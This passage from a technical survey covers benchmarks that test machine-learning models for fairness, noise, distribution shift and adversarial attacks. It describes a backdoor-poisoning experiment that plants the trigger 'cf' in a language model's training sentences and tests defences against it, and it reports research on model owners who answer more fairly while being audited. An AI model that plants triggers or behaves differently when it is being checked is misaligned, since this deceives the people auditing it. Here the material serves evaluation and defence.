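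The employment and unemployment tasks use the same American survey but gave very different results. The positive label is much rarer in the unemployment task, where the errors mostly turned negative labels into positive ones. Organisers therefore can't assume one census task represents the others.

Wrong test labels distort the measured gap too. Suppose group B has 200 people who would repay, but the bank's records wrongly list 50 of them as defaulters. If these errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the model approves 40 of the 50. Its measured TPR is still 80%, but its measured FPR in group B rises from 10% to 14%, since 120 of the 850 recorded defaulters got a loan, so the model appears to approve too many defaulters in group B.

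A model that has learned the same error is more dangerous. If it rejects all 50 and still approves 120 of the other 150, its true TPR in group B is 60%. Its measured TPR is 80%, the same as in group A, so the results hide a real gap of 20 points. A benchmark should therefore put group-dependent errors only in the training labels.

Fairness-aware training isn't a reliable remedy for corrupted labels. Jackson and colleagues found that it helped only if its constraint matched the attribute with the corrupted labels. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a correction for such labels, cites earlier evidence that some fairness-aware methods end up more biased than ordinary ones. Constraints that use the recorded labels inherit their errors. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows in lending simulations that enforcing it removes every gap only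 when the labelling bias has a particularly simple form.

Wrong labels can also create part of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy. Defrance and colleagues note that a model that stops copying a bias loses accuracy on test labels that contain the bias, but needn't lose accuracy on better labels.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

A gap changes under shift when the new population hurts one group more than another. Write $L_a(0)$ for the clean loss in group $a$ and $D_a(c)=L_a(c)-L_a(0)$ for the damage under condition $c$. Then

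$$L_a(c)-L_b(c)=\big[L_a(0)-L_b(0)\big]+\big[D_a(c)-D_b(c)\big]$$

Yang and colleagues use this kind of sum to explain how the gap between women and men changed for an X-ray model trained at Stanford. At first, the rates at which the model gave sick women and sick men the all-clear differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On X-rays from Boston, the gap was 3.2 points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The same sum works for noise and attacks.

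In the main experiment, researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections. Models that performed better in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For diagnosing fluid around the lungs, the fairness gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For diagnosing collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and positive but weak for three more.

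Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds carries over exactly when base rates change but, within each group, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features as before. This shift can change demographic parity, though. If the share of group B who would repay rises from 20% to 35%, the bank's unchanged model approves 34.5% of the group, and the parity gap falls from 21 points to 10.5. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments match the theory, but they constructed the shifts to satisfy its assumption.

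Real hospitals may not meet the theory's assumptions. Error rates changed in the X-ray example, which should not happen under the theory if the model and its decision threshold stay fixed. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset, which may explain some of the change. A benchmark should fix the threshold in advance, because a new hospital would need labelled images to choose its own.

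The evidence on shift over time is more reassuring. Ding and colleagues trained an income model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap between racial groups barely changed, and models adjusted to meet parity in 2014 still met it in 2018. Results were unpredictable when a model was moved between states, and parity in one state often disappeared in another. This may be because national base rates change slowly, while states differ a lot. The four years were fairly calm, so the results don't rule out a sudden change, such as one caused by an outbreak that affects one group more than others.

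Several methods are meant to keep a model fair under shift. Asiaee and Aryan estimate the new base rates from unlabelled data and set a separate threshold for each group. For one shift in the Adult data, this cut the parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. The separate thresholds probably account for most of the drop in the gap, because on artificial data the gap was almost as small without the new base rates. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* adds generated images to the training data and tests models on a different X-ray collection from the one they were trained on. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trains models to stay stable under any mix of groups, so developers don't need to know the mix in advance.

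Yang and colleagues suggested a simpler way to choose between trained models, which is to pick the one whose internal features contain the least information about a patient's group. On average, models chosen this way had smaller fairness gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. The method is useful when there are no data from the new site. However, the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce a value that small, so the test probably counted 1,000 resamples of the same settings as separate evidence.

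An evaluator without data from the new site can also calculate a worst-case fairness gap. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) finds the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the test data. In 10,000 trials with samples of 1,000 credit records, this worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset. It is a cautious estimate for small shifts, but a new hospital's patients may differ from the test data by much more than the chosen distance.

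An evaluator whose dataset includes both groups and sites still needs to analyse them together. In one set of tests, *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images in several visual styles, pools the styles to measure fairness without the influence of shift. That provides a baseline, but a combined benchmark also needs the fairness gap between groups within each style.

### Unequal damage from attacks

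A model can be equally accurate for two groups on clean data but easier to attack on one of them. Suppose it is 90% accurate for both. If an attack within the budget turns a fifth of the correct answers in group A and half of those in group B into errors, robust accuracy is 72% for group A and 45% for group B.

Most of the evidence concerns classes of objects. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with first showing that adversarial training creates large differences in performance between classes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists several proposed causes, including that some classes are simply harder. A difference between classes becomes a gap between groups of people if, for example, one group has more cases of a disease that an attacker can easily make the model miss.

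Fairness methods can also make attacks easier. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, giving a small group more influence in training can move its examples closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller change to the input is enough to flip the model's prediction.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested attacks and parity together on the Adult dataset. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network without sex as an input. The adversary could change six numeric columns, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. A fairness budget $\tau$ limited the squared difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women on attacked training records. A budget of 0.015, for example, allows a difference of about 12 percentage points.

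The table shows results under attack, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is in percent, and the gaps are men's rate minus women's, in points.

| Training | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap | Network: balanced accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 62.8 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 71.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 74.2 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
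| Adversarial, budget 0.025 | 70.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 73.1 | 14.8 | 1.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.015 | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.005 | 59.0 | 0.3 | −19.9 | 67.0 | 2.9 | −22.5 |

The attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by about 5 points. Adversarial training prevented most of that growth but hardly changed the gap on clean data, which stayed between 18 and 19 points. The last three rows form a parity frontier, which shows how much robust performance falls as the gap narrows. A middle budget halves the gap and still performs better under attack than ordinary training. At the tightest budget, logistic regression loses the robustness it gained from adversarial training and does worse under attack than the ordinary model.

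As the budget tightens, the TPR gap changes direction. The approval-rate formula explains this when it is rearranged for men ($m$) and women ($w$):

$$\text{parity gap}=\pi_m(\text{TPR}_m-\text{TPR}_w)+(1-\pi_m)(\text{FPR}_m-\text{FPR}_w)+(\pi_m-\pi_w)(\text{TPR}_w-\text{FPR}_w)$$

Men have the higher base rate, so the last term is positive for any useful model. The parity gap can reach zero only if men have a lower TPR or a lower FPR than women. The budget at which the TPR gap reverses is uncertain because results near that point varied by about 5 points between runs.

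These results don't show that adversarial training generally leaves group gaps unchanged. On clean data, it raised the TPR gap of logistic regression from 12.2 points to 17.3, although the increase is about the size of the variation between runs. Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 study, co-written by Rivas, in which adversarial training worsened an equalized odds measure on the same dataset. The attack Rivas and Frank used was fairly weak, with ten steps from one starting point, and was designed to cause errors, not to widen the gap. An adversary who wanted to discriminate might do more harm, so a benchmark should include that goal in at least one threat model.

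Poisoned training data create a sharper conflict, because some methods help small groups by giving unusual training examples more weight, while some defences delete such examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025) found that the extra weight could raise the success rate of a poisoning attack from 0% to over 97%. Deleting suspicious examples also removed real members of small groups and cut performance on those groups from 55% to 41%. Combining the two approaches didn't solve the problem. Reliable group labels might, since the method would no longer have to guess who belongs to a small group.

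Robustness and equality can improve together. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, changed how they labelled training examples and report 53.5% better adversarial robustness than standard adversarial training, with 5.7% less imbalance between classes. Clean accuracy also rose, though the reduction in imbalance was small. *GF-Score* measures differences between classes in trained models without running an attack, so it can serve as a low-compute first check before a full attack on each group.

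### Gaps that mislead

A gap can close because the better-off group does worse. When Rivas and Frank added the 0.015 budget to adversarial training for logistic regression, the rate of positive decisions on clean data fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by only 1.0 for women. The share of high-earning men whom the model identified fell by 15.8 points, while the share of high-earning women rose by 4.5. A strong attack can also close a gap by reducing accuracy to zero in every group. Organisers should therefore print the worst group's rate beside every gap, and treat a smaller gap as an improvement only if that rate hasn't fallen. Any minimum standard should apply to the rate as well as the gap.

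Missing group labels limit what a benchmark can measure. Only two of the six X-ray collections in the study by Yang and colleagues record race, so the study provides little evidence about racial gaps at new hospitals. The researchers also dropped patients with missing values for an attribute. If hospitals fail to record this information more often for people in emergency care or people who don't speak the local language, dropping those patients could hide the ones for whom the model performs worst. A benchmark should report results for "unknown" as a separate group.

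Some methods are designed to keep models fair when the training data contain wrong group labels. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tests one with up to 90% of these labels altered, but calculates fairness from the true groups. A benchmark that adds this noise also needs correct group labels in its test data, because wrong ones make real gaps between groups look smaller.

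The worst results can be hidden in intersecting groups. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* cites evidence that X-ray models miss disease more often in underserved groups, and more often still where several disadvantages overlap. In one test by Jackson and colleagues, errors in an intersecting group that made up 6.5% of the data more than tripled a measure of unequal odds.

However, chance alone widens the largest measured gap when groups are small and numerous. Suppose a model's underlying true positive rate is 80% in each of eight groups, and each group has 100 positive test cases. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 11 points on average. Organisers should compare the observed gap with the gap expected from a model whose underlying rates are equal across groups, and choose the intersecting groups before they see the results. Otherwise, models will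 score worse simply because the test includes more groups.

### Dishonest audits

People who run or supply an audit may want an unfair model to pass. Some audits combine results from several organisations because no single one has enough suitable data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which hospitals or employers test a model on their own private records and share only the counts. In one test, a language model that flagged toxic comments had a true parity gap of 23 points between comments about Christians and Muslims. Two dishonest auditors working alongside 20 honest ones could invent counts that moved the estimate into the range treated as fair.

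The Auditopus system limits each auditor to a fixed number of queries per round and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. It reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed. Auditopus assumes the dishonest auditors don't work together. An auditor who told the same lie in every round might also look consistent, although the query limit would restrict the damage.

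Honest auditors can also get the wrong answer if they average their local gaps. Suppose a model flags 50% of the comments on one forum and 10% on another, whatever group they mention. The gap on each forum is zero, so the average is zero too. But if 90% of the comments about group A come from the first forum and 90% of those about group B come from the second, the model flags 46% of comments about A and 14% of those about B. Biswas and colleagues therefore add up the counts before calculating the gap. A benchmark with several hospitals should do the same for its overall result, but also publish each hospital's counts to show whether the overall gap comes from differences between hospitals, as it does between forums in this example.

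The model's owner can cheat too, by giving fairer answers during the audit than in normal use. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider an owner who watches the audit's progress and alters answers to hide a disparity. With extra queries, their method can still estimate the disparity if the owner corrupts each comparison between groups with a probability below one half. They also find a trade-off between reliable auditing and keeping the model confidential. Organisers can avoid this manipulation by running submitted models on their own computers. If a developer offers only remote access, organisers can mix the fairness tests with ordinary queries and repeat some of the tests later from an account that the developer can't link to the benchmark.

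## Turning the results into scores and decisions

A hospital that needs one model, and a leaderboard that needs an order, both have to reduce these results further, and the method they choose can decide the winner. Here are two invented models on a balanced two-class task, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Shift | Attack | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 88 | 80 | 20 | 85 |
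| B | 88 | 82 | 76 | 50 | 70 |

### Ways to summarise a model

The table above is a full profile. It loses nothing, but readers have to weigh five numbers for every model. The usual shorter summaries disagree about A and B:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores | 73.6 | 73.2 | A |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 | B |
| Pass mark of 80 for the worst group | Passes | Fails | A |
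| Average rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Belongs to the set of models that no other model beats on everything | Yes | Yes | Neither |

A's lead on the mean is fragile. A is 30 points behind under attack and an average of 8 points ahead on the other four scores. If the attack score has weight $w$ and the other four share the rest equally, A's lead is

$$8(1-w)-30w=8-38w$$

Model A wins if the weight on attacks, $w$, is below 21%, and equal weighting makes it 20%. Organisers could unintentionally change the winner by listing ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in separate columns. Attacks would then make up a third of the mean, and B would win if the two columns had similar results. Corso and colleagues say that the weights should depend on the application, although they used equal weights in their own combined score. A leaderboard could show the weight at which two models change places, which is more informative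 than a lead of 0.4 points.

The minimum exposes a hidden weakness but ignores all the other scores. B could lose 20 points of accuracy under noise and keep the same minimum. The result also depends on how strong the organisers made each threat. If the attack were mild enough for A to score 72 and B 74, the minimum would be 72 for A and 70 for B, so A would win. The lowest of many measured scores also tends to be lower than the model's true minimum accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 24 settings, and each setting uses 400 separate pictures, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 76% on average.

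Pass marks stop a strength in one area from making up for a failure in another. Only A passes with a mark of 80 for the worst group, only B passes with a mark of 40 under attack, and neither passes if both marks apply. But a model at 79.9 fails while a nearly identical one at 80 passes.

Average rank ignores the size of differences, so model A's 4-point lead under shift counts as much as model B's 30-point lead under attack. Ignoring size is easier to defend when the tests' units aren't comparable.

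A model belongs to the set in the last row if no other model is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Finding this set requires no weights, but the set grows quickly with the number of scores. If the scores were unrelated to one another, about four of 20 models would belong to the set with two scores and about 14 with five.

A leaderboard should therefore show the full profile, mark the models in this set, and let readers sort them by their own weights or pass marks. If it also shows a mean, it should leave out worst-group accuracy and make that a separate requirement. Otherwise, better results on clean pictures can offset a model's failure on one group. Researchers at Princeton similarly kept safety out of their average for AI agents.

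### Ratios to clean accuracy

Corso and colleagues scored performance under shift and attack as a ratio to clean accuracy, to separate a model's robustness from its general performance. Under shift, B scores higher on this scale because it keeps 0.86 of its clean accuracy (76/88), while A keeps 0.84 (80/95). But A classifies 80% of the shifted pictures correctly and B only 76%, so patients at the new hospital would be better off with A.

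Using the ratios can also change the overall winner. If the evaluator uses them for noise, shift and attack and keeps the other two scores unchanged, the means become 75.6 for A and 78.9 for B.

A model's mean score can even rise when its clean accuracy falls. If B's clean accuracy fell to 80% and nothing else changed, its mean would rise from 78.9 to 82.0. If both classes were equally common in every test set and group, a program that gave the same answer for every picture would score 50 on clean data and 50 in each group. It would keep all of that accuracy under noise, shift and attack, so its mean would be 80, higher than A's or B's.

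Like effective robustness, ratios are better for studying training methods than for choosing a model, so the benchmark should rank models by plain accuracy.

### One metric for five kinds of data

*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) offers another way to put different tests on one scale. The benchmark uses clean, corrupted and attacked pictures of known classes, pictures of unfamiliar objects, and unrecognisable pictures such as static. The model may reject a picture when its confidence is below a threshold. Spratling sets this threshold so that the model accepts 95% of the clean pictures it classifies correctly, and uses it for all the other data.

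The model earns credit for a picture if it accepts the picture and labels it correctly, or if it rejects a picture it would have mislabelled. With unfamiliar objects and unrecognisable pictures, only rejection earns credit. The detection accuracy rate is the share of pictures that earn credit. Spratling calculates it for each kind of data and averages the five results, so adding datasets of one kind doesn't give that kind more weight.

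The table shows results in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in five ways. PixMix blends training images with complex patterns, and RegMixup adds blends of two training images. The last column is the average excluding the two kinds of data that the model should reject.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unfamiliar | Unrecognisable | Mean of five | Mean of first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
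| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 59.2 |
| With noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 78.1 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 | 61.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 | 63.4 |

PixMix has the best mean over five tests but almost no resistance to attack. Adversarial training comes last on that mean but first on the mean over three tests, so the ranking depends on which tests are included, even though they all use the same metric. The wider set of tests did reveal a real weakness in the CIFAR-100 model that led RobustBench for ℓ∞ attacks when Spratling tested it. The model gave wrong results on about 94% of unrecognisable pictures.

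The metric also gives a lot of credit for rejecting. A model that classifies 60% of clean pictures correctly and rejects all its mistakes scores 97%, while a model that classifies 95% correctly but can't tell its mistakes from its correct answers scores 90.5%. A clinic using the first model would need a doctor to look at 43% of the pictures, compared with 5% for the second. A benchmark that allows models to reject inputs should therefore report how often they do.

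Spratling also tried a threshold that accepts 99% of the correctly classified clean pictures. PixMix stayed first, but the ordinary model's mean fell from 63.0 to 48.1, just below that of adversarial training. The choice of threshold therefore affects the middle and bottom of the ranking more than the top.

### Tests as voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply it to benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average the scores, from ordinal ones, which use only each task's ranking. Most ordinal benchmarks use the mean win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins. If there are no ties, this puts the models in the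 same order as their average rank.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of these conditions:

- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two.
- The rule gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of votes.

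Average rank violates the third condition. Suppose B's developer also submits four slightly worse copies of B. They rank third to sixth on everything except attack, where they push A from second place to sixth. A's average rank goes from 1.2 to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.8, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover cardinal benchmarks, but Zhang and Hardt show that such benchmarks have a similar problem. If someone replaced half of the clean test labels with random ones, A's expected clean score would fall from 95 to 72.5 and B's from 88 to 69. A's lead on clean data would halve, and B would have the higher mean, 69.4 to 69.1.

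Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could alter real leaderboards. For seven cardinal benchmarks, they searched for the amounts of label noise that changed the final ranking most. For eleven ordinal benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would reorder that top fifth. They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

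More diverse benchmarks were less stable. Diversity's correlation with the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. Its correlation with the largest move of any single model was 0.77 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.50 for ordinal ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move about 85 places in a ranking of 100. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are more similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and the largest move was a third of the possible range.

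These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a task's labels, which amounts to dropping the task. But even when at least half of the labels in every task had to stay intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45% of the possible range. The trade-off is awkward for a combined benchmark, which includes noise, shift and attacks because models rank differently on them. Its designers could make the overall ranking more stable by dropping tests that rank models differently from the rest, but the benchmark would then miss the differences it was built to measure.

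Other voting rules avoid some of these problems. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers several as alternatives to the mean. The simplest is pairwise majority, under which A beats B by four scores to one however many copies of B enter. But pairwise majority can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. For example, *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models on logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

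Gordienko and colleagues prove that such cycles can't occur under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that the number of measures is odd and the models can be arranged on a line so that each measure ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Models arranged from the most accurate on clean data to the most resistant to attack might come close to this. In tests with small sets of language models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, but many of those tests used several near-identical measures of accuracy. The figure was 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, which is closer to a benchmark of competing goals.

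When there is a cycle, they recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, organisers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner, 18 gave a shortlist and one gave nothing useful.

Mean win rate, however, looks better at resisting cheating. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to reach first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority. A likely reason is that memorising a test can lift a model's accuracy far above the leader's, but its win rate only slightly above,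 because the leader's win rate is already near the maximum. The calculation keeps the list of competitors fixed, so it doesn't cover the trick with four copies of B. Organisers who use win rates should therefore limit how many related models a developer can enter.

### Intervals, ties and many comparisons

A's lead of 0.4 points on the mean is too small to matter. If each of the ten scores came from a separate sample of 1,000 pictures, the 95% interval for the lead would be about ±1.5 points. Narrowing it to ±0.4 would take about 14,400 pictures per score.

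Testing both models on the same pictures usually narrows the interval around the difference in their scores. Under shift, A leads by 4 points, with an interval of ±3.6 if the models were tested on different sets of 1,000 pictures. If they were tested on the same 1,000, and only A was right about 70 of them and only B about 30, the interval shrinks to ±1.9, because pictures that both models get right or both get wrong add no uncertainty to the difference.

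For more complicated scores, evaluators can use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, recalculate the whole ranking, and do this many times. Gordienko and colleagues applied this to their rankings by accuracy, speed and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the new samples on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 75.6%.

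Two models should count as tied if the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. Ties don't always divide models into separate groups, because a third model can be tied with both A and B even when A is clearly better than B. Giving each model a range of ranks avoids this problem. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse.

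Large leaderboards also produce false differences by chance. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair on five scores takes 950 tests. If all the models were equally good, testing at the usual 5% level would give about 48 false differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which roughly doubles the width of each interval here. A's 4-point lead under shift would then be borderline, with an interval of about ±4.0. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real differences. Organisers can also name a few main comparisons in advance and correct only for those.

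Pass marks need intervals as well. A reasonable rule is that a model passes if the whole interval is above the mark, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. With 1,000 pictures from its worst group, A's 85% has an interval of ±2.2 points, so A passes a mark of 80. With 150 pictures, the interval is ±5.7 points, which includes 80, so the result is undecided. Requiring a model to pass every test can also reject good models. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

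### Who sets the pass marks

Corso and colleagues set no pass marks because acceptable values depend on the application. They cite the aviation standard DO-178C for failure rates as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, and point out that much higher rates are acceptable in some medical settings because the alternative is risky too.

One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A benchmark can't confirm a failure rate anywhere near that low. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent examples, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. To meet such a target, engineers would need a whole system in which backups catch the model's errors. A rate per hour also suits accidents better than attacks, because an adversary who finds one failure can repeat it at will.

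European law sets no comparable number. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring those levels. Under an introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should declare the expected performance in the instructions for use. A hospital should therefore be able to read a model's stated accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify whether 80% under shift is enough.

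These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The National Law Review lists hiring, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The rules were originally due to apply to these uses from August 2026. The later date applies to medical devices. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment that moved the dates also changed the civil aviation regulation, which governs AI inside aircraft.

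The postponement gives officials more time to write standards, tools and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Harmonised standards are technical documents that explain how a product can meet a European law. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only after suitable standards were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for Annex III. The final law uses fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of putting Article 15 into practice, to help the people who write the standards and benchmarks.

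Standards may eventually fix how to measure robustness, but a single pass mark for every use is unlikely to make sense. The people responsible for the consequences are better placed to choose pass marks than benchmark organisers. A clinic could start from its current practice. If its doctors detect 85% of melanomas, it could require the model to detect clearly more than 85% in every skin-tone group, on both blurred and sharp pictures. The pass mark for attacks depends more on what other safeguards are in place. An insurer that pays for surgery based only on the model's output shouldn't accept B's 50% under attack, but one that has a doctor review every claim might.

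## Building the platform and keeping its results valid

A clinic can apply its own pass marks to a model only if the benchmark ran every model the same way and still measures what its designers intended. Running models consistently is mostly ordinary software engineering, but keeping the test valid gets harder every year because developers learn the test and attacks improve.

### From submission to report

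The closest existing software to such a benchmark is Amulet, a Python library that Waheed, Duddu and Szyller introduced in *AMULET* (2025) and have since revised. It covers eight risks: three to security (altered inputs, poisoned training data and stolen models), four to privacy, and unequal treatment of groups. Attacks, defences and metrics are separate modules, so a researcher can apply a defence against one risk and measure its effect on another. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 other libraries and found none that could do this or that covered security, privacy and fairness together. Those libraries also differ so much in design that their results are hard to compare.

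A combined benchmark can use the same modular approach, starting with a common model interface that every submission has to fit. A finished model needs a function that takes raw inputs and returns a score for each class, and ideally a second that returns gradients. A training method needs a function that takes a training set, a random seed and a computing limit, and returns a model. The model should do any resizing or cleaning of a picture itself, so that every attack budget applies to the same original picture.

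Each task has an entry in the task registry that holds the data, the split between sites, the group labels, the main metric and the permitted changes to an input. Organisers should never edit an entry in place. If they correct 50 labels, they should publish a new version and keep the old one, or readers will compare scores from two different tests without knowing it.

Threat modules act on the training set, the test data or the finished model. Each module should return data in the format it received, so that the modules can run in whatever order the condition specifies. Amulet partly enforces this with an automatic test that rejects new code if a defence lacks the expected function. But a module can have the right format and still contain a weak attack, so Amulet's developers also repeated published experiments. Their attack left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 3.8% robust accuracy, close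 to the 0.8–3.5% in earlier work. Developers should repeat a few such experiments whenever a platform's code changes.

The runner turns the list of conditions into jobs. It should start with the tests that need the least computing time and skip attacks on pictures the model already gets wrong. If a job crashes, the runner should record the result as missing rather than as a wrong answer.

Metric modules should work from saved predictions and never call the model. The platform therefore stores one row for each test example in each run, with the condition, the seed, the software versions and the model's scores. For the small design of 72 evaluations described earlier, 10,000 test pictures would produce 720,000 rows, which fit easily on a laptop. Organisers can use these rows to compare two models on the same pictures, add a new group to the analysis, or recalculate most results after correcting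 a label. The runner has to repeat attacks on a relabelled picture, however, because the original attacks were designed to change the model's prediction from the old label.

The platform's last step is to produce a report, which outsiders should be able to regenerate. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, cites a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks in which only four provided scripts for replicating their results. Publishing the code, settings and software environment with every report takes little effort if the platform already stores them.

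### What Amulet's text experiment revealed

To test whether their design was easy to extend, Waheed and colleagues added support for text. They wrote a class for text datasets, a wrapper for language models, and modules that plant and remove backdoors in text. They didn't have to change any existing attack, defence or metric. A private training routine that they had tested only on pictures and tables also ran on a language model with three billion parameters.

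They then fine-tuned this model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 67,349 sentences to recognise positive and negative opinions. The adversary inserted the meaningless string "cf" into some training sentences and gave them all the same label, so that the model would learn to give that label whenever "cf" appeared. The table shows the percentage of test sentences on which the attack worked, averaged over five runs. Private training limits the influence of each training record and adds noise, and a smaller privacy budget means stricter limits. ONION, a defence designed for this kind of attack, deletes words that look out of place.

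| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, budget 1 | Private training, budget 8 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 50.2 | 54.7 | 8.1 |
| 3,367 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 8.3 |

Like the other threats, poisoning needs tests at several strengths, because testing only one can be misleading. A benchmark with only 67 poisoned records would rank private training above ONION, while one with only 3,367 would make private training look useless against backdoors.

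The protection fades because private training limits each record's influence separately, so thousands of records that push the model in the same direction can still change it. Theory only roughly predicts where this happens. Waheed and colleagues cite a bound under which an adversary needs at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\tau$ records to improve the attack by a factor of $\tau$, where $\epsilon$ is here the privacy budget. For a hundredfold improvement at a budget of 1, that is only five records, so the bound did not guarantee the protection found experimentally at 67 records. Private training also reduced clean accuracy from about 96% to 90% at the stricter budget. ONION's steady results are limited too, because "cf" is easy to notice. An adversary who knew about ONION would probably choose an ordinary phrase.

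Amulet isn't ready to run a combined benchmark. It has no modules for natural shift, label noise or corruption, and it attacks inputs with plain PGD instead of AutoAttack. It measures group gaps but has no attack designed to widen them. It also can't combine two defences that both act during training, such as adversarial training and private training. A benchmark can avoid this last problem by accepting a whole training procedure as one submission, so developers combine the defences themselves. Organisers could reuse Amulet's poisoning and fairness modules, but they would need a new runner. Amulet evaluates pairs of defences and risks, while a combined benchmark has to apply several threats to the same input.

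### Rules for entrants

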